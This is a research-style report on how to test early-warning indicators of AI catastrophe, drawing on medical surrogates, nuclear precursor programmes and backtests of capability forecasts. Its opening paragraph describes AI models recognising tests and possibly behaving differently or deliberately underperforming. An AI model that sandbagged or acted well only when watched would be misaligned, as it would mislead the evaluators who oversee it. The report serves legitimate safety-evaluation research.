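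A model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes this as a growing difficulty for evaluators. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere, so a reassuring result from a test of behaviour becomes weaker evidence. In a test of ability, a model could deliberately do badly, but it can't solve a problem that is beyond it just because it knows someone is watching. Evaluators who have ruled out cheating can therefore trust a high score on an ability test more than a low one. This is a problem for a warning indicator, because people take a low score to mean that they don't need to worry yet.

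### When to check again

Whoever maintains an indicator can watch for signs that its earlier validation no longer holds:

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The best model's confidence interval extends past the hardest task | Whether the test can still separate strong models |
| Public and private tasks give different results | Contamination, and whether a few tasks dominate the score |
| New models gain on the indicator but not in comparable real work | Agreement with other measures |
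| Companies start training on the same kind of task | Whether the score still predicts success on other kinds |
| Models often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test | Whether results hold up in more realistic settings |
| A company or regulator attaches a new decision to the score | Whether the evidence supports that use, as Messick would ask |
| The testers change the tasks, the scoring or the software around the model | Whether the old and new versions agree on the same models |

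The first of these signs had already appeared in March 2026, when the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours on a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. The January change to the suite shows why the last sign matters. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new version. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. A forecaster with an alert threshold of three hours would have learned only in January that GPT-5, released the previous August, had crossed it.

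## Choosing earlier events to test against

An indicator can measure the right property and still forecast nothing. To find out, researchers need events to compare its warnings with. When the target event has never happened, they have to use a *stand-in outcome*, an event that people can observe now and that takes the target event's place in the test. For the hacking claim, the candidates look like this:

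| Kind of stand-in | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller version of the event | An attack costing $1 million in which AI agents did most of the work | Large attacks may need something that small ones don't |
| Intermediate milestone | A model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software without help | It may not lead to costly attacks |
| Near miss | AI agents get deep into a power company's systems before defenders stop them | Someone has to judge how close it came to disaster |

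A smaller version of the event is the easiest to define, because the forecaster only has to lower the figure in the original claim. The forecaster can also check whether size matters by scoring the indicator separately on attacks costing over $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If the hit rate stays about the same, that is some reason to expect it to hold at $1 billion. If it falls from 80% to 60% to 40%, the indicator probably tracks something that matters less for large attacks. Few attacks will have cost over $100 million, so the hit rate for that group will be rough.

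### Finding milestones with a causal map

Milestones take more work, because someone has to decide which ones matter. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for identifying these milestones, which they call "canaries". They intended canaries to serve as warnings, but canaries can also be stand-in outcomes for testing other indicators. If an indicator gave no notice of the canaries, there is little reason to trust it to predict the event expected to follow them.

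The method has three steps:

1. Experts propose milestones. The organisers ask them only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, for example, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, which is the ability that would overcome it.
2. Experts draw a causal map. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Mixed groups each draw a map, and the organisers merge the maps, using discussion and a vote to settle what remains in dispute.
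3. Experts pick out the milestones with far more outgoing arrows than the rest. These are the canaries.

A later version, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024, reprinted from a 2021 article), also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a single milestone that blocks the way to an important one. Bottlenecks make better stand-ins than milestones with many arrows, because the target event can't happen until AI has passed them. A milestone with many arrows may make the event more likely, but the event could still happen by another route.

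For the first application, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts. Nine worked in machine learning, and five worked in other areas of computer science and specialised in AI. The other 11 came from philosophy, psychology, animal cognition, mathematics, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The target event was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. One opening question was what the experts thought deep learning would never be able to do.

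The answers produced 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves, so the second and third steps rest on two people's judgement, and they call the results preliminary. They picked two canaries, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. Symbol-like representations let a system break what it perceives into separate, reusable concepts, and flexible memory lets it store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. The later version added a third, the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as other people's intentions.

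AI systems have since clearly passed several of the 34 milestones. They write grammatical text, answer questions about long stories and images, and find mathematical proofs. People still disagree about whether they have passed others, such as common sense, and nobody knows how to tell whether a model has conscious perception. Systems of the same kind later completed programming tasks that take people hours and took over simulated company networks. This fits the general idea that progress on some abilities comes before progress on many others.

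It is a much weaker test of the map itself. Cremer and Whittlestone drew arrows from symbol-like representations to grammar and mathematical reasoning, so these representations, the canary, should have come first. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have them. If they do, the canary appeared but nobody could tell when. If they don't, the map was wrong to treat them as a precursor to those abilities. We can't tell which is true because the milestones had no tests attached. Cremer and Whittlestone did suggest that researchers build benchmarks for the canaries, and a milestone can't serve as a stand-in until someone does.

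In the later version, Cremer and Whittlestone also give an example of how a narrower question helps. To find warning signs of AI-driven election manipulation, they would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. In their hypothetical answer, voters notice they are talking to a bot and leave. Researchers could measure that by recording how long people keep talking. Cremer and Whittlestone expect maps to be less reliable the more abstract the target event is.

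They also recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because monitoring a useless one does less harm than missing a real one. That works for a watch list but not for a test, because it lets in milestones unrelated to the target event. An indicator that predicts those milestones will look better than it is.

### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers have the most experience with this problem. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes or die can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for these. As *Informed decision‐making* explains it, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate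 Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers use to check this:

- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- Once researchers account for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, the last condition amounts to

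*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*).

Suppose two groups of patients have the same blood pressure, but only one group takes a drug to prevent strokes. If the drug works purely by lowering blood pressure, both groups should have the same risk of stroke. If their risks differ, the drug also acts in some way that blood pressure doesn't capture. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls requiring equal risk "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", since few surrogate measures capture everything a treatment does.

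The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case in which suppressing a warning sign led to more deaths. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 such patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

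The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reported 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 among those on placebo. Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs had increased the kind of death that doctors hoped they would prevent. The investigators still didn't know why. The drugs improved the surrogate, which was correlated with death, but they also did harm by some other route.

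Prentice's conditions can't be applied directly to an AI catastrophe, because three of the four require data on the true outcome. They are still useful as questions. For the last condition, the question is what else could make the target event more or less likely without changing the stand-in.

### Milestones that lead somewhere else

Extra heartbeats did forecast deaths, which is all a warning indicator has to do. CAST tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths, and its result matters here because AI companies also act on their indicators. A model that a company has trained until it stops failing a safety test may be no safer in use.

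An indicator can also mislead when nobody interferes with it, if the milestone it predicts doesn't bring the target event closer. Many early AI researchers saw chess as a step towards general machine intelligence. Chess programs improved fairly steadily for decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend could have predicted roughly when one would beat the world champion, as IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of chess positions, which did little to bring general intelligence closer.

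The same could happen with biological weapons. If attackers mostly lack laboratory skill or materials, correctly predicting when a model will match expert virologists on a written test does very little to help predict when an attack will come. According to Jackson and colleagues, such gaps can arise because developers design most AI tests to be repeatable and easy to compare across models, while real harm depends on people who adapt and on many steps that affect one another.

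Even a stand-in that lies on some of the paths can flatter an indicator. Suppose that an indicator gives a warning before 90% of the stand-in events and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose also that 60% of the target events would come by way of the stand-in, and that the indicator has no special insight into the rest. Its hit rate for the target event would then be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

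A forecaster who reported only the 90% would be badly overstating what the indicator can do.

### Putting a number on a near miss

Near misses are useful because some of the steps toward a disaster have already happened, but it is difficult to work out how far each one got. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the regulator does this for nuclear power plants, where the target event is damage to a reactor's core.

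Nuclear plant operators must report safety-related events to the regulator. A contractor checks the reports against a fixed list of criteria and screens out about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest. For the serious ones, they use a risk model of that plant, which works out the combinations of failures that would damage the core. They make whatever failed in the event fail in the model too, leave the other equipment with its usual chance of failing, and allow for repairs that the crew might have made. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was merely out of order for a while, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over that period.

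The regulator normally calls an event a precursor if the conditional probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Its estimate for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama is 0.4, one of the highest. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the crew had to cool it by other means.

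These probabilities give researchers many graded cases where they would otherwise have almost none. Researchers could use these cases to test, for example, whether plants with poor maintenance ratings go on to have worse precursors. Counting near misses would be a much poorer test, because a few of them can account for most of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk.

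The timing of the analysis matters too. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event that the regulator now rates at one in a thousand. Eighteen months later, a stuck relief valve was central to the accident at Three Mile Island, and the regulator set up the precursor program only after that. *The fair reward problem* (2019) also mentions a Three Mile Island precursor that nobody analysed in time to raise the alarm.

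The probabilities still come from models, and most of these estimates can't be checked directly because core damage is so rare. Changes in the method can also look like changes in risk. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) warned against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports because the selection rules and models had changed so much over the years.

### What AI would need to copy this

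The first requirement is a steady supply of reports. Sattison explains that nuclear power had this from the start. The law required operators to report events, penalties were severe, and the regulator stationed inspectors permanently at each plant, which made events hard to hide. The program's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors, fewer than one in a hundred.

Nobody collects reports of AI near misses on anything like this scale. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers publicise their successes but not their failures. Existing incident records also often leave out which tools or abilities the AI system used. As one remedy, participants discussed a trusted third party modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They also suggested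 legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith.

A duty to report near misses needs a definition of a near miss. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical industries require reports even when no harm has occurred. For example, one nuclear operator had to report a problem with a backup containment system although there was no sign of a meltdown. The paper proposes tying AI incidents to claims that developers make in formal "national security cases". It acknowledges that this would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, which seems a serious flaw if the aim is to collect near misses.

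The risk model is the hardest thing to copy. Nuclear engineers know a plant's parts and can estimate how often they fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this approach assumes people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI. Most current AI risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others.

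Whether barriers fail independently can greatly change the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an analyst scoring the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face decided that three barriers had stood between it and a catastrophe, with a 20%, 10% and 5% chance of failing. If the barriers are independent, the probability that the break-in would have led to a catastrophe is one in a thousand. But agents able to get past the first barrier may be unusually capable. If their chances of getting past the other two are 50% and 25%, the probability is one in 40, and nobody has the data to tell which estimate is closer.

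A cruder version is already possible, in which a panel that has not seen the indicator's values ranks AI incidents by how many safeguards were still working when each one stopped. This is enough to test whether higher indicator values come before closer calls. Researchers can also check parts of a risk model separately. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with randomised trials of how much AI helps novice hackers, before adding the trial results to the model.

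### Accepting or rejecting a stand-in

Reject a stand-in if any of these is true:

- Nobody can tell whether and when it happened without looking at the indicator.
- The forecaster chose it after seeing how well the indicator predicted it.
- Nobody can describe the steps that lead from it to the target event.
- The target event could easily happen without it.

Accept it, but give the result less weight, if any of these is true:

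- There are only a few cases, or no negative cases.
- The indicator does worse on larger or more serious cases.
- Something that barely affects the stand-in, such as access to materials, could prevent the target event.
- Companies are already trying to improve their scores on the indicator.
- The stand-in might come so soon before the target event that predicting it says little about lead time.

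## Backtesting on past jumps in AI capability

A *capability jump* is one milestone that can serve as a stand-in outcome. It is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. AI benchmarks have dated public results going back years, so researchers can check whether an indicator would have predicted past jumps. They do this with a *backtest*, which gives the forecasting method only the data available at the time of each prediction. They first have to decide which rises were jumps, which researchers have argued about since 2022.

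### What counts as a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Accuracy stays at the level of guessing as models grow, then suddenly climbs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, indicators based on trends will fail when people most need a warning.

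Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token has the same chance *p* of being right and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
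|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by 15 points at every step, but the last step raises the score from 11% to 60%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the effect is most misleading when researchers have tested only a few widely spaced models.

Other researchers think some jumps remain after a change of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored some multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on all of a question's options. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object that this score can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the questions. If four answers are equally common, a model that goes from always being certain of option A to giving every option 25% improves its average score from 1.5 to 0.75. They prefer metrics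 that show whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues also define emergence by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by model size. Under their definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also saw emergence on two benchmarks after switching to a continuous metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as further exceptions to Schaeffer's argument.

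A jump that comes from the choice of metric can still matter to people who need a warning. Snell and colleagues point out that the results policymakers care about are often all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack needs ten steps to go right, a smooth rise in success per step can still produce a sharp rise in successful attacks. Success per step can climb for a long time while almost every attack still fails, so forecasters who track it may get a warning that they would miss by counting successful attacks.

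A backtest needs a fixed rule for what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues required the gap between the best and worst scores to be over 100 times the median gap between neighbouring models. That is so strict that if ten models in a row each gained one point and the next gained 50, the result would not qualify, because the ratio would be only about 60. A simpler rule might be that a jump is any quarter in which the best score rises by at least 15 points more than the earlier trend implied.

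"Best score" should mean the best from any company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. But in R&D World's comparison, Mythos scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad and another model scored 95.2%, so the field hardly jumped on that test.

### How to run the test

With a rule for jumps in place, the backtest has five steps:

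1. Choose a starting date and freeze the data as they stood then, including the list of benchmarks in use.
2. Fit the forecasting method to the frozen data.
3. Predict the next period, for example whether the next quarter will contain a jump.
4. Move the date forward by one period, add the new data and repeat.
5. Score every prediction, including those for periods without a jump, and score a simple baseline on the same periods.

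The order of dates matters when splitting data for a backtest. Machine-learning researchers often split data at random into one part for fitting and another for testing, but here a random split would let the method use data from 2025 to "predict" 2024.

Comparing a forecasting method with a simple baseline shows whether the method adds anything. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on questions from different years and tried to predict each model's score on the following year's questions. Using a model's latest score as the prediction gave about a third less error than using the average of all its earlier scores. On monthly data, methods that modelled the trend did better still. Beating a long-run average is therefore too easy a test. The study followed fixed models as the questions changed, so it doesn't show how to predict the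 scores of new models.

Average error can also hide a complete failure to predict jumps. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 2 points in 18 quarters and by 30 points in two others. Someone who predicts a 2-point rise every quarter will miss both jumps but be wrong by only 2.8 points on average. Researchers therefore need to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as well. If they study only cases that ended in a jump, they will have no negative cases, and almost any earlier change could look like a sign of a jump.

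An AI model that makes the predictions in a backtest may already have access to the outcomes. In *FinForesight* (2026), a set of backtests in finance, three AI models seemed to have memorised some outcomes from the period covered by their training data. Testing them on later events did not fully solve the problem, because they could find the outcomes through web search. On one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23 higher in the backtest than on live events. Restricting the search to information available at the time cut the gap to 0.19, and also filtering out leaked information cut it to 0.008.

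### A backtest of six forecasting methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting the best score that AI models would reach on a benchmark. It used 38 language models and six benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, hard science questions and tests of following instructions.

Each method starts from one of two inputs, a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. The direct methods fit an S-shaped curve from the input to the benchmark score. The others first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, and then fit the curve from ability to score:

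ability = *c* × input + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × ability + *b*)))

One of the two ability measures is an Elo rating calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The other, PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This is called an expanding window. They counted errors only on frontier models, meaning those that had the best score so far. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1, were:

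| Route from input to score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was therefore off by about 8 percentage points and the worst by about 20. This is accurate enough to be useful for forecasting ordinary progress. But Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods only with one another, not with a forecast of no change, and they did not score jumps separately. Some of the test windows were only two months long, and few models counted as frontier models. The best method's reported error is also slightly too low, because they used the same data to choose the method and to score it.

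### How its forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026. They used release date and Elo, the second-best method, because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating but many lack some of the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

The forecasts covered three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts.

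Scores on such tests depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting the best out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale and colleagues put around it, and 62% with the best public software. They therefore made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. The forecasts for weak elicitation, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, are hard to check because companies report results with much stronger elicitation. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, based on runs with little elicitation.

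Epoch AI reports the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people that the AI Digest had run a year earlier:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Median survey forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after OpenAI announced o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
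| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have been 26 points too low on SWE-bench Verified (or 9 points, starting from o3) and 47 points too low on Cybench. The statistical forecast beat that baseline on both benchmarks, and its errors were not much larger than in the backtest, although it was predicting much further ahead. It did badly on RE-Bench, where the survey was almost exactly right. Part of its error on RE-Bench may come from elicitation, and the final score covered only five of the seven tasks.

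The Cybench result shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on one model release. Anthropic measured 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 tasks, compared with 60% for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the forecast of 66% had been scored between those two releases, and no other model had scored above 60%, it would have looked slightly too high instead of much too low.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when strongly elicited models would reach 90%. For SWE-bench Verified, their central estimate was March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that April. For Cybench, their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. R&D World lists Mythos at 100% that April, at the start of the interval. According to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, on a selection of 35 tasks. Anthropic released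 that model in February, so by this measure a model passed 90% before the interval began. The selection makes a difference, though, since the same notes put Opus 4.5 at 89% on the 35 tasks. The Cybench forecast was too slow by either measure.

The SWE-bench Verified score is harder to interpret because the benchmark was becoming unreliable. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports another overestimate, in which the forecast was 85% by mid-2025 but the best score was 74.5%. When several forecasts miss in the same direction, the forecasters may have misjudged AI progress, or the test may be flawed.

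OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that the test was faulty. The best score had risen by only 6 points in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of these were impossible, no model could honestly score above about 84%, let alone reach the forecast of 87%. Epoch AI puts the share of faulty problems lower, at 5–10%.

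Some of the flawed problems were clearly solvable, since Mythos later scored 93.9%. OpenAI's audit suggests contamination as one explanation, because all the frontier models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Memorised answers may therefore partly explain why the forecast of when models would reach 90% was nearly perfect. Forecasters scoring a backtest have to check the benchmark as well as the prediction.

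### Predicting an ability before it appears

Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores that had usually already started to rise. Two studies from 2024 addressed the harder problem that Wei and colleagues had raised: predicting an ability while models still show little or no sign of it.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) thought that earlier researchers had too few models. Researchers usually study how performance grows with size within one family of models trained in the same way, which often gives them three to five points. When so few points are spread over a huge range of sizes, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues combined 77 models from 21 families. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computing into ability, so the researchers used scores on standard benchmarks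 to place the models on a common scale. Three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Pimpale and colleagues got the idea for PC-1 from this work.

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The results followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than ones based on training compute, even though in many cases the weaker models had been only slightly better than guessing. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them on 20 newer models that September.

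The main test splits the models by strength instead of date, so it is not quite a backtest. A small model can be newer than a large one, so the fit may use information that nobody had when the large model came out. The check on newer models avoids this problem, but it covered only about four months.

Snell and colleagues worked with models that had not yet learned a task. They found that fine-tuning a weak model on examples of the task makes the ability appear earlier, and that more examples bring it forward further. They described the score by

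score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing and *E* is the loss at which the ability appears. Until the loss falls below *E*, the score stays at *B*. By fine-tuning on different amounts of data, they could watch *E* move. They then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

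They fitted this to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions on larger models from the same series. The predicted loss was close to the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the most advanced versions to see how early the method would still have worked. It worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with models trained using 4.3 times less computing than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. The mathematics result was unstable because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

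These factors translate roughly into lead time. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 gives about 19 months' notice and a factor of 1.9 gives about eight. Better training methods would shorten both lead times, because a later model would need less extra computing to reach the same loss.

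Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the ability had already appeared. They could not have checked the predicted date otherwise, but the test has no negative cases as a result. Their one forecast for an ability that had not appeared was that models in Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to solve hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. The largest model in that series has 70 billion, so nobody has been able to check this forecast.

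These methods have since become harder for outsiders to apply to the best models. Snell's method needs access to a model's weights and training loss, which companies rarely release for their strongest systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026 and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model released in 2026. Ruan's method can work without compute figures because it relies on benchmark scores, but benchmarks saturate. AI companies have the missing data for their own models, so they could run these tests and publish the results.

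### How a good backtest result can mislead

Even if a backtest uses only data from before the test period, someone choosing indicators in 2026 knows which trends continued and will tend to pick those. Pimpale and colleagues found that release date was a better predictor than training compute when combined with either ability measure. But release date can predict ability only while progress keeps a steady pace, and anyone working in 2025 could already see that it had. A fairer test would take its indicators from a document written before the test period, such as an old company safety framework, and test all of them.

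Hindsight also affects the choice of events. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the Daily Oracle benchmark generates its questions from news articles that report the outcome. A backtest of AI jumps built from news reports would have a similar flaw, because journalists write about breakthroughs and rarely about quarters without one.

The benchmarks may also be a biased selection, because developers have little reason to keep reporting a test on which their models don't improve. Suppose scores on 30 new benchmarks start to rise, and 15 of them jump within a year while the other 15 stall. The early rise would then predict a jump correctly half the time. If developers drop ten of the stalled benchmarks, a researcher who looks back later will find 20 with an early rise, of which 15 jumped, and will conclude that the signal is right 75% of the time.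 Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is in AI. Researchers could limit it by using the list of benchmarks as it stood at each date, as long as someone runs later models on the abandoned ones.

Even a large table of scores may contain few independent jumps. One strong new model can raise the best score on a dozen benchmarks in a day, and these jumps are closer to one case than to twelve. Researchers should therefore group jumps by the model release that caused them before calculating a hit rate, and the confidence limits on that rate will usually be wide. The measurements may also share a source. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results on capability and impact came from METR's time-horizon programme, so any bias in METR's tasks would affect all 52. Costa calculates that the whole collection is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources.

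Joining results from two versions of a test can create a false jump, because the change of test can look like faster progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. A tenfold difference between systems on the old version corresponded to about a sixteenfold difference on the new one, though the exact figure is uncertain with so few systems.

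A change in how AI systems work is harder to guard against. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their methods almost entirely to models that had improved through more and better initial training. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which also improve by doing much more computing before they answer. Its o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative for this reason, and the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were. Backtests on the earlier models could not have shown how large this error would be.

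Researchers can at least include an earlier change of this kind in the test period and report the errors around it separately. Once a method is in use, a run of misses in the same direction suggests that something has changed. If a sound method is equally likely to guess too high or too low, and its errors are independent, five misses in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With quarterly predictions, observing five misses would take 15 months.

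## Signals of approaching tipping points and how they have been tested

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the system behind the trend changes. Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for a warning sign that would still work when this happens. They study *tipping points*, thresholds at which a small extra push moves a system into a very different state. For example, a clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years, then quickly turn murky, and may stay murky even after the farmers use less. Their proposed warning sign is attractive for events that have never occurred because, in theory, it needs no past cases and little knowledge of how the system works.

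### Why recovery slows down

A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, a pattern researchers call *critical slowing down*. Similarly, a marble nudged in a bowl takes longer to settle back at the bottom as the bowl becomes shallower. Researchers don't have to cause the shocks, because weather and other disturbances do so all the time.

A simple linear model shows what to look for. Let *x* be the system's distance from its usual state, *r* the rate at which it recovers and *s* the size of the random shocks:

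d*x* = −*rx* d*t* + *s* d*B*,

where d*B* is random noise. After a time *t*, a fraction e^(−*rt*) of any shock remains. If *r* is small, old shocks linger and pile up, so measurements spread more widely and each one looks more like the last:

variance = *s*² / (2*r*)

lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−*r*).

Lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next, taken here one unit of time apart. With *s* fixed at 1, the figures are:

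| Recovery rate *r* | Time for a shock to halve | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation | Distance left to the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.78 | 6% |

The last column applies to the most studied kind of tipping point, a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) explains that the recovery rate near such a point falls with the square root of the remaining distance. Most of the rise in variance therefore comes late. If the pressure on the system rises steadily and reaches the tipping point after 100 years, the variance doubles only after 75 years and quadruples only after about 94.

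Larger shocks can also raise the variance. If *s* doubled while *r* stayed at 1, the variance would rise from 0.5 to 2, just as in the table, but the autocorrelation would stay at 0.37. Researchers therefore usually track both. Autocorrelation can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as longer spells of bad weather.

### Collapses that happen by chance

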